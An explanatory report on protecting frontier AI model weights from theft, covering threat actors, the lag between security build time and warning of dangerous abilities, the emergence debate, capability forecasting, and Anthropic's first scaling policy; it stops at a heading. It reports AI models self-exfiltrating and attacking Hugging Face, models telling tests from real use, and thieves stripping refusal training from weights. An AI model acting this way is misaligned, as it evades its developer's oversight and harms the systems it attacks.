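# Setting security requirements for AI model weights when dangerous abilities appear without warning

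## Model weights and the problem of setting their security in advance

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. They encode the model's abilities, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Developers of frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time) therefore try to prevent exfiltration, which is the copying of weights out of the developer's control by an outsider, an insider or an AI system.

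How much security a model's weights need depends on how much harm people could do with the model if they stole it. A developer can't test for this until it has at least a partly trained model, and a dangerous ability can appear within a single training run. The strongest security takes years to put in place because it requires new buildings, new hardware and vetted staff. The developer therefore has to choose a level of security before it knows how dangerous the model will be.

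### What weights are and where they sit

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units arranged in layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between those units. These strengths are numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The trained model answers a question by passing the text through the same numbers. The weights are stored as large files. Later work takes much of its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), which put the size of frontier models at terabytes. At two bytes per weight, one terabyte holds 500 billion weights.

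The files are worth stealing because they hold the result of all the work and money that went into the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while having a finished model process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) costs less than half a cent. Weights are also easier to guard than the know-how behind them, because they form a distinct digital object and, at several terabytes, are too large for anyone to memorize. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the methods for improving AI systems are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a brief conversation.

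A developer that locked the weights in a vault would have to stop using them. RAND distinguished five settings in which weights need protection. The training cluster produces them. Researchers then work on the trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. The company's own staff use the model (internal deployment), often before any customer does. Servers run it for the public, and they must hold the weights in working memory because every answer is computed with them. Some customers run the model on their own premises. Researchers may also put a copy on a separate server for convenience, and a forgotten copy on a poorly secured machine undoes the protection of all the others. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk, said that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to move them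 back into data centres.

Experts disagree about how many people and programs should have access to a model's weights. Training, fine-tuning, serving customers and studying a model's internal workings all require direct contact with the weights, and each involves engineers and a lot of code. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed insisted that no developer could secure its weights without drastically cutting the number of authorised people, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. Better tools can resolve part of the disagreement, since most jobs don't require anyone to extract the weights. An engineer can send inputs through a narrow interface and get results back without being able to copy the file. But someone has to build that interface, and it restricts researchers who are used to running any code they like.

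### How theft differs from misuse through a product

Most people use frontier models as a service. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, defines a closed model as one that users can reach only through the developer's interface, which lets the developer see who is using it and for what, and update, restrict or withdraw it. A person who wants help with a weapon has to get past those controls on every attempt.

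A thief has to get past the security around the weights only once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the protections that developers of closed models combine: training the model to behave safely, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and enforcement of usage rules. None of them gives reliable assurance once other people hold the weights. The finding concerns models that developers publish on purpose, but a stolen file is technically the same thing. The classifiers are separate from the weights, so the thief can run the model without them, and the developer can't enforce its usage rules by closing an account. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is part of the weights, but the thief can remove it with further training, as Thiergart stressed in her talk. Further training can also make the model better at whatever the thief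 wants to use it for.

Copied weights also cannot be recalled. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied for it access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. A developer that discovers misuse of its product can tighten a filter the same day, but it has no such control over leaked weights.

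Thieves still face some problems after stealing a model's weights. Anderljung and colleagues note that frontier models seldom run on consumer machines, so a small gang would have to rent computing power or sell the weights to someone who has it. The stolen copy would also lack the developer's later improvements. Weight security does little, however, against distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's outputs and so copies some of its abilities without access to the weights.

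### Who might take them, and what for

Criminal groups can sell what they steal or extort money for it, and RAND places the best-known hacking gangs in the same class as well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. Insiders belong in that class too, because stopping them takes a comparable effort, though partly by different means. Employees already have access that gets them past most of the defences. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Outsiders can also gain an insider by bribing or extorting an employee, or by getting their own candidate hired.

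States are much harder to defend against. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. How often states mount such operations is hard to know. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of such attacks they were aware of had never become public, so a count of publicly known incidents will be too low.

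The newest potential threat to model weights is the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI system that tries to copy itself out, or that an attacker has turned, as a form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of the danger, but their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at it. This threat would have seemed speculative in 2023. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models, which had got out of internal testing, had carried out the attack. No weights were stolen in the attack, but security staff now have to plan for models that attack computer systems without their developer's intent.

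A thief's reasons for stealing a model depend on what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous abilities includes helping a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons, and hacking on a scale that could cause catastrophic harm. Automated AI research is a more recent concern, because a model able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up the building of its successors. Thiergart and colleagues take a company approaching that point as their main case, and argue that such a model's value would come increasingly from work inside the company and less from sales to customers.

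Which thieves matter most depends on what the model can do. A model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen is most worrying in the hands of a small group that could not otherwise make one, so keeping out criminals and terrorists already removes much of the risk. For a model that automates AI research, the likely thief is a rival state with data centres to run it in, so defences that stop only criminals would not be enough.

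### The timing problem

Suppose adequate security takes L months to build, and tests give W months of warning before a model has the dangerous ability. If the developer starts building when the warning comes, the weights are under-protected for L − W months. With illustrative values of L = 30 and W = 3, the gap is 27 months.

Published estimates of L vary with the attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that developers could complete most of its urgent measures, such as gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, within about a year if they gave them priority. For defences against the most capable attackers, it suggested about five years. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft standard, instead wants the slow parts in place by 2028 or 2029, so that a company can reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, within six months of deciding to. The table keeps the invented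 W of 3 and adds an invented 1% monthly chance of theft while the gap lasts.

| Case | L (months) | Gap (months) | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 30 | 27 | 24% |
| Urgent measures, RAND | 12 | 9 | 9% |
| Defence against the most capable attackers, RAND | 60 | 57 | 44% |
| Six-month switch-on, Thiergart and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 3% |

The direction of the percentages matters more than their exact values. Theft of the weights can't be undone, so the total risk grows each month that security falls short, and improving security later does not recover weights that have already been stolen.

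L is long because much of the work is physical. Thiergart and colleagues cite building shielded facilities, buying hardware and assembling specialist teams, and warn that such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Security features inside AI chips take years to develop, and customer requests made after the design stage come too late. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes the same point about data centres and supply chains.

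W is short and may even be negative. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow, but the timing problem also arises because developers miss abilities that a model already has. Anderljung and colleagues describe users improving a released model's performance by asking it to reason step by step. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If a developer discovers an ability two months after the model acquired it, W is −2 and the 27-month gap becomes 32 months. Delaying release does not shorten the gap, because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model.

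The formula assumes that the developer carries on, but the developer could instead stop the training run or move the model somewhere more secure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that the US government build small, highly secure pilot data centres, which could also provide emergency housing for models found after training to need that security. A developer that keeps training the model where it is can lengthen W by setting its alarm well below the dangerous level (a safety buffer), or shorten the remaining L by doing the slow work early.

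### Four ways to set a requirement

The most intuitive rule ties security to measured ability. The developer sets a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability, then tests its models and strengthens security when one reaches that level. Bengio and colleagues call arrangements of this form if-then commitments. They spare developers the expense of heavily securing harmless models. But they work only if the developer knows in advance which abilities matter and how to elicit them in tests, and has reason to think that W is at least as long as L. By the estimates above, that last condition is far from met for defence against states.

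A proxy gives earlier notice. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computation used in training, and mentioned 10^26 arithmetic operations as a figure that perhaps no model had reached in 2023. A developer knows how much computation it plans to use before training begins, and has probably ordered the chips long before that. But it also needs to know how computation translates into danger, and that relation shifts. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation, and Bengio and colleagues add that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. A fixed threshold will therefore miss models that are more and more capable.

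One can also set the requirement by the attacker the weights must be safe from, such as a criminal syndicate. RAND's security levels work this way. Engineers can then design the security without knowing the model's exact abilities, but they need to know what the attacker can do. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about the strongest. Somebody still has to decide which attacker a given model must be protected against, and RAND was explicit that its levels don't settle that.

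The last option is to set a date in advance. The task force's 2028/2029 goal needs no test result to trigger it, so a failed test cannot delay it. The date depends on a forecast of when dangerous abilities will arrive and an honest estimate of L. For the forecast, Thiergart and colleagues rely on the companies' own expectations, including OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The weights will be exposed if the forecast is too late, and an early forecast means spending money on protection before it is needed. IFP estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and observes that a company that invests heavily in security on its own loses ground to competitors that don't.

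Security measures that take a long time to build seem to need a fixed deadline, because by the time a test could justify them, it would be too late to start. Tests can still guide the other decisions. For example, a company might build the secure facility by a set year, then use tests of its models' abilities to decide which models to put there and when to accept the facility's restrictions on daily work. The task force's plan to build first and activate later already takes this approach.

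None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. But open-weight models also affect the value of securing closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the leading open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier, so securing any single closed model may help for less than a year before a comparable one is free to download. A developer with a 27-month gap, though, would leave each new model exposed during the months when nothing comparable was public.

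## 2020–2023: Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

How much warning developers get of a dangerous ability depends on how abilities change as models grow. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers described two patterns that are hard to reconcile. A model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as training computation increases, so developers can forecast it long before a training run ends. But success at a particular task can stay near zero across many model sizes and then climb steeply. The abilities that matter for weight security, such as hacking or designing a pathogen, are particular tasks, so developers need to know whether these jumps are real and whether anyone can predict them.

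### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers measure a model's error with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means 15%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that the loss followed a power law. With enough training data, the loss equals (K/N)^0.076, where N is the number of weights and K is a constant, so doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by about 5%. For computation, the exponent is 0.050 if the developer divides the computation well between model size and data. Ten times the computation then cuts the loss by about 11%. Some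 of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this at the largest sizes they trained.

A developer can use such a law to predict the loss of a large model by training much smaller ones and fitting a curve to their results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after training began, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation.

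### Tasks that jumped

The best-known jump in ability comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers tested models of several sizes on 2,000 problems of each arithmetic type and counted only exact answers. The full model, with 175 billion weights, got 80% of three-digit additions right. The next largest, with 13 billion, solved two-digit sums only half the time and harder problems less than 10% of the time. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 13-billion model got 8% of three-digit additions right and that every model below 6 billion weights got under 1%. Memorisation can't explain much of this, since only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems were found in a search of the training data. The model's mistakes included failing to carry a one, which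 suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic gave two further examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but when the size then roughly doubled, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance over all text changes slowly.

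Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. The table lists some of these abilities and the scale at which each first appeared.

| Task | Model family | Weights | Training computation (operations) |
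|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (telling apart a word's meanings) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

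When GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark, OpenAI suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later did better than chance after enough extra scaling. A developer that blames a model's design for its failure on a hazardous task could likewise be proved wrong by the next model.

The thresholds in the table can also differ between model families. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Better training data may explain the difference. The published curves have wide gaps. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so nobody could see whether its arithmetic improved abruptly or gradually between those sizes.

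### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. They reasoned that if the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, as the scaling law describes, the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly too. But a test that demands an exact answer of n tokens gives credit only when all of them are right, which happens with probability p^n if errors are independent.

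For a five-digit answer, the chance of an exact match goes from 3% to 59% when p rises from 50% to 90%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits, n(1 − p), falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. Multiple-choice tests also distort progress, because a model scores zero on a question until the right option becomes its most probable one, and then it gets full marks, even if that option's probability has been rising gradually over several model sizes.

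Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact scoring, ability seemed to appear suddenly on longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of digits that needed changing, the jump disappeared. The earlier tests had also been too short to detect rare successes, and when they generated more test problems, they found that even the small models beat chance under exact scoring.

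They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many claimed examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished when they switched to a score based on the probability the model gave the right option. Finally, they produced artificial jumps in image models, whose abilities had not been thought of as emergent. Small networks that compress and redraw pictures improved smoothly, but appeared to gain the ability to redraw them suddenly when they counted only pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

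The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. Suppose a task has 30 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes with probability 0.9^30, or 4%. At 99% per step, it finishes 74% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated how many steps a task can have before success falls to a chosen rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right. The last column below shows this length for s = 50%.

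| Accuracy per step | Success on a 30-step task | Steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 4% | 7 |
| 95% | 21% | 14 |
| 99% | 74% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a short test, but it adds about 70 steps to the length of task the model can finish. The table also shows why a small test can miss a growing ability. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time has about an 88% chance of failing all of 100 separate 30-step tasks, in which case its testers would probably record that it could not do the task at all.

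### Why the jump can still matter

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even at model sizes where scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't the issue. Schaeffer and colleagues' point about multiple-choice tasks addresses much of this objection, but they write that language models may still have emergent abilities and that some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages.

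*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises steadily on a finer one. For weight security, the label matters less than which score tracks the harm. In reply to the mirage argument, Anderljung and colleagues argued that pass-or-fail measures are often the ones that matter, as when people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. A thief who needs a working weapon gains little from a plan that is right in 27 steps out of 30 if he can't tell which three are wrong. If the chance of getting all 30 steps right rises from 4% to 74%, the stolen model is worth more to him, even though accuracy per step rose by only nine percentage points.

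How well this reply works depends on the task. A thief who can easily check results and try again doesn't need a high success rate. At 4% per attempt, 16 independent attempts give about even odds of succeeding at least once. Many hacking tasks are like this because the attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so the danger builds up before the success rate jumps. Attempts to make a pathogen are harder to repeat, because each one takes time and materials and the cause of a failure may not be clear. An expert could also repair the faulty steps, which makes a mediocre model more useful to him than to a novice. A developer can therefore learn little about danger from a single pass rate without also knowing who is likely to use the model and how much a failure would set them back.

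The 30-step example also simplifies by assuming a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and gave them all the knowledge and instructions they needed. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, fell from nearly perfect on the first step to below 50% within 15 turns. Models became more likely to err when they could see their own earlier mistakes, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering mostly avoided the problem. Short tests can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do over a long task, depending on the model.

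Some jumps remain even when performance is scored differently. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer (the standard design for language models) can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scores. The mirage argument therefore explains many of the published curves, but probably not all of them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as disputed.

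### Attempts to forecast particular abilities

If progress is smooth behind most jumps, a developer might forecast a jump by measuring the right thing, but it is hard to choose that measure beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of a wrong answer in mathematics, which could be judged less wrong if the number is closer or if the model made only one faulty operation. The two choices can lead to different forecasts. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper did not explain how to predict which measures would jump, or when.

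Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on a set of Python programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method only works for problems that the small models can solve at least occasionally, given many attempts, so it can't predict whether a larger model will succeed at a task that every smaller model fails. Security planners worry most about that case. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". On one task, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

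*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. Whether a model answers correctly depends on the probability it gives each wrong option as well as the right one, so forecasting only the right answer's probability is not enough.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared models that others had already trained. They found that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly often followed smooth S-shaped curves when plotted against a measure of general ability, and that results from weaker models could help predict those of stronger ones. The loss threshold of Du and colleagues is another signal, but researchers can't locate the threshold until they have seen the ability appear in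 one model.

Fine-tuning can give warning of an ability before any ordinary model shows it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training a small model directly on a task made the jump in performance occur at a smaller scale. By varying the amount of fine-tuning, the researchers could estimate when ordinary models would make the jump. They tested the method on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, and in the best cases correctly predicted the jump for models trained with up to four times more computation. That is useful, but a developer can increase computation by much more than four times in a single generation of models.

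Forecasts became more precise in 2025 and 2026, but abilities without existing test scores remained hard to predict. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) calculates the loss with more weight on the tokens that matter for a given ability. This predicted task scores during the training of the researchers' own models with a mean squared error of 0.0001, or a typical error of about one percentage point. It also predicted scores for larger models in several open model families. The method only works for tasks that already have scores to fit.

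*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of computation, rather than a single model's score. This suits a security planner, who cares about what a thief could get out of the weights. However, the paper notes that scaling laws for particular tasks are noisier and less reliable than those for loss. It also notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely because of what their developers did afterwards.

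Models that differ only in their random starting point can end up with different abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines small open models with 14 million to 410 million weights, each trained from ten random starting points. Earlier work by Zhao and colleagues had found that models of the same size often either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the starting point. Larger models were more likely to succeed. The new experiments linked the sudden gains to moments in training when a model learned which earlier parts of a text to attend to. If frontier models behave similarly, developers may be able to use scale to estimate how likely the next model is to have an ability, but not to predict whether it will.

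The most specific early warning so far comes from looking inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The models first developed a component that tracks the previous token, and its appearance gave about 975 training steps of notice, or 15% of the run. The predicted order matched the actual order almost perfectly. But in a language designed to fool the method, this signal raised a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn induction. Combining it with signals from other parts of the mechanism removed the false alarms.

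Howe limits the result to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already know. Nobody has an equivalent list of precursors for designing a pathogen. Even with such a list, 15% of a 100-day training run would give a developer 15 days' warning, which is enough time to pause the run or move the weights but not to build a more secure data centre.

### Gains after training

Even a developer who perfectly predicted a model's abilities at the end of training could be surprised later, because people find ways to make the same weights perform better. GPT-3 answered 4% of four-digit addition problems correctly with no worked examples, 14% with one, and 25.5% with several. Anderljung and colleagues list other methods, such as fine-tuning on task-specific data, giving the model a calculator or search engine, using another model to search for better prompts, and building the model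 into a larger program.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compared such methods by estimating each one's compute-equivalent gain, meaning how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. The estimates come from published benchmark results, and a method that helps greatly on one task may do nothing for another, so a developer can't multiply the gains together. Still, a typical gain was larger than the fourfold range over which Snell and colleagues could predict a jump.

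Results from later reasoning models suggest that gains after initial training can be much larger on some tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model failed to complete four steps when it answered without reasoning first. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5, with reasoning, passed 2,100 steps in 2025.

Testing a method on a small model does not reliably show what it will do for a large one. In results that Wei and colleagues gathered, asking models to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion weights or fewer and helped only much larger ones, although other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. A developer that abandoned a technique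 after testing it on small models could therefore underestimate what its largest model can do.

A thief who keeps a copy of the weights can also use methods invented after the developer's tests. The security requirement should therefore reflect what someone might eventually get the model to do, which is one reason companies later added safety buffers to their thresholds.

### Planning security from uncertain forecasts

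A developer can closely forecast the next model's loss, but can't use that forecast to list the hazardous tasks the model will be able to perform. The developer may not have thought of some of those tasks. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that nobody specifies these abilities in training and that nobody has tested models on every possible task.

But a developer can be fairly sure that some hazard will appear even if it doesn't know which one, so a low probability for each hazard doesn't justify weak security overall. Suppose a developer is watching ten hazardous tasks, and its next model has an independent 10% chance of becoming capable at each. The chance that it becomes capable at at least one is 65%. These numbers are invented, and real abilities tend to rise together, which would lower the figure.

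The same security measures protect a model's weights whichever ability appears, so a developer can begin general improvements based on a forecast that the next model will be much more capable. Deciding how far to go is harder because it depends on whether the new ability would lead states to try to steal the weights, as a jump in hacking ability like the one in 2026 could.

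## 2023–2024: The first company rules tying security to dangerous abilities

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulation should cover the development of frontier models as well as their use. They reasoned that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and that regulators cannot reach criminals and hostile governments who get hold of the weights. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous.

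Two months later, companies began publishing rules of their own, which relied more on testing.

### The if-then design

The idea came from ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked each developer to name the abilities its current protections could not safely handle and the protections it would need instead. The developer would then test its models for early signs of those abilities, and pause if the signs appeared before the new protections were ready. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer kept its commitments.

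METR's main example was a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer would need strong security against theft before it could safely build such a model, and monitoring and restrictions on its use before releasing it. A developer that found itself with such a model and inadequate security should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models like it until its security improved. In that case the design has partly failed, because the dangerous weights exist without adequate protection.

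Developers can't test for this ability directly by giving novices the model and seeing whether they could make a weapon, so they use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a model that does badly on the easier task probably can't help a novice make a weapon. A model that does well may still be harmless, but the developer can no longer rule out the danger, and acting at that point leaves a safety buffer.

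People could support the design without agreeing on how soon AI would become dangerous, which was part of its appeal. Those who expected danger soon would expect strict safeguards to follow, while others would expect little more than some testing. The design also gave security teams a target to plan for. METR acknowledged that nobody knew whether tests could catch early signs of dangerous abilities without constant false alarms, and that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones carried on. For the second problem, it suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if rivals posed an unacceptable risk, provided the developer told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

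### Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, into effect on 19 September 2023, with METR's help. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

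| Level | What the model can do | Security for its weights |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly nothing catastrophic, like a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Hardened against opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of surviving and copying itself without human help | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; states unable to succeed without significant expense |
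| ASL-4 (an early guess) | Is the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, for example | Theft prohibitively costly for states, even with help from employees and the model itself |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2. It separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one, and treated weight security as protection against the second kind. Anthropic therefore had to have ASL-3 security ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, whether or not it planned to release the model.

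The definition of ASL-3 also took theft into account. A model qualified if anyone could bring out the dangerous ability with extra work costing less than 1% of what the model cost to train. This applied even if the model refused dangerous requests, since a thief could probably remove the refusals with more training within the same budget.

The policy included five sample tasks for self-copying, such as writing a simple computer worm, that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate quite easily. With only ten tries, though, a model with exactly that success rate would fail all ten 35% of the time. Anthropic was still developing its tests for biological weapons and published no pass mark for them.

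Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training its first ASL-3 model, so that it didn't have to write detailed rules for systems nobody had built. But it also expected ASL-4 security to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". If ASL-4 abilities arrived a year after ASL-3 ones, a company that waited for the definition before starting work would have the necessary security years too late.

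### Effective compute and the sixfold buffer

Models improve through better methods as well as more computation, so Anthropic scheduled its tests by effective compute. This is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods. If a company doubles its training computation and finds a method that makes each operation twice as effective, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic proposed to track it through measures such as the cross-entropy loss. A particular ability could still jump while such a measure improved only modestly.

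The policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The company aimed to set the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute.

The buffer had to be larger than the test interval because a model might pass the alarm level just after a test. Suppose the alarm level is 1 and the dangerous level is 6. A test at 0.99 does not trigger the alarm, and the next test comes at about 4. That test triggers the alarm, but the model is then only a 1.5-fold increase from the dangerous level.

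If effective compute grows g-fold each year, it takes 12 × ln(F)/ln(g) months to grow F-fold. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) put average growth between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year, the product of growth in computation (4.2-fold), better training methods (2.8-fold) and improvements made after training (3-fold, an informal estimate). The first row below uses that rate. The second row counts only improvements made after training. The third follows a single 100-day run at constant speed and assumes that effective compute rises in proportion to the operations performed.

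| Source of growth | Fourfold rise | Sixfold rise | Last 1.5-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress, 35-fold a year | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
| Improvements after training, 3-fold a year | 15.1 months | 19.6 months | 4.4 months |
| One 100-day training run | 2.5 months | 2.7 months | 1.1 months |

At the average rate, the warning would come 1.4 to 6 months before the dangerous ability. Both figures are well short of the year that RAND allowed for even its urgent measures. The buffer gave Anthropic enough time to notice a problem and stop development, but not enough to improve security while development continued.

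Anthropic's policy called for pausing training if a test warned of dangerous abilities before ASL-3 security was ready. If the security was ready, the company would switch it on and continue. During a pause, it would check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development threatening imminent global catastrophe.

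During a pause, however, the model's weights remain under the old security, and a thief could keep improving a stolen copy. If improvements after training continued at threefold a year, the copy would become dangerous within 4.4 to 19.6 months, depending on how much of the buffer was left at the time of the alarm.

### OpenAI's forecasts

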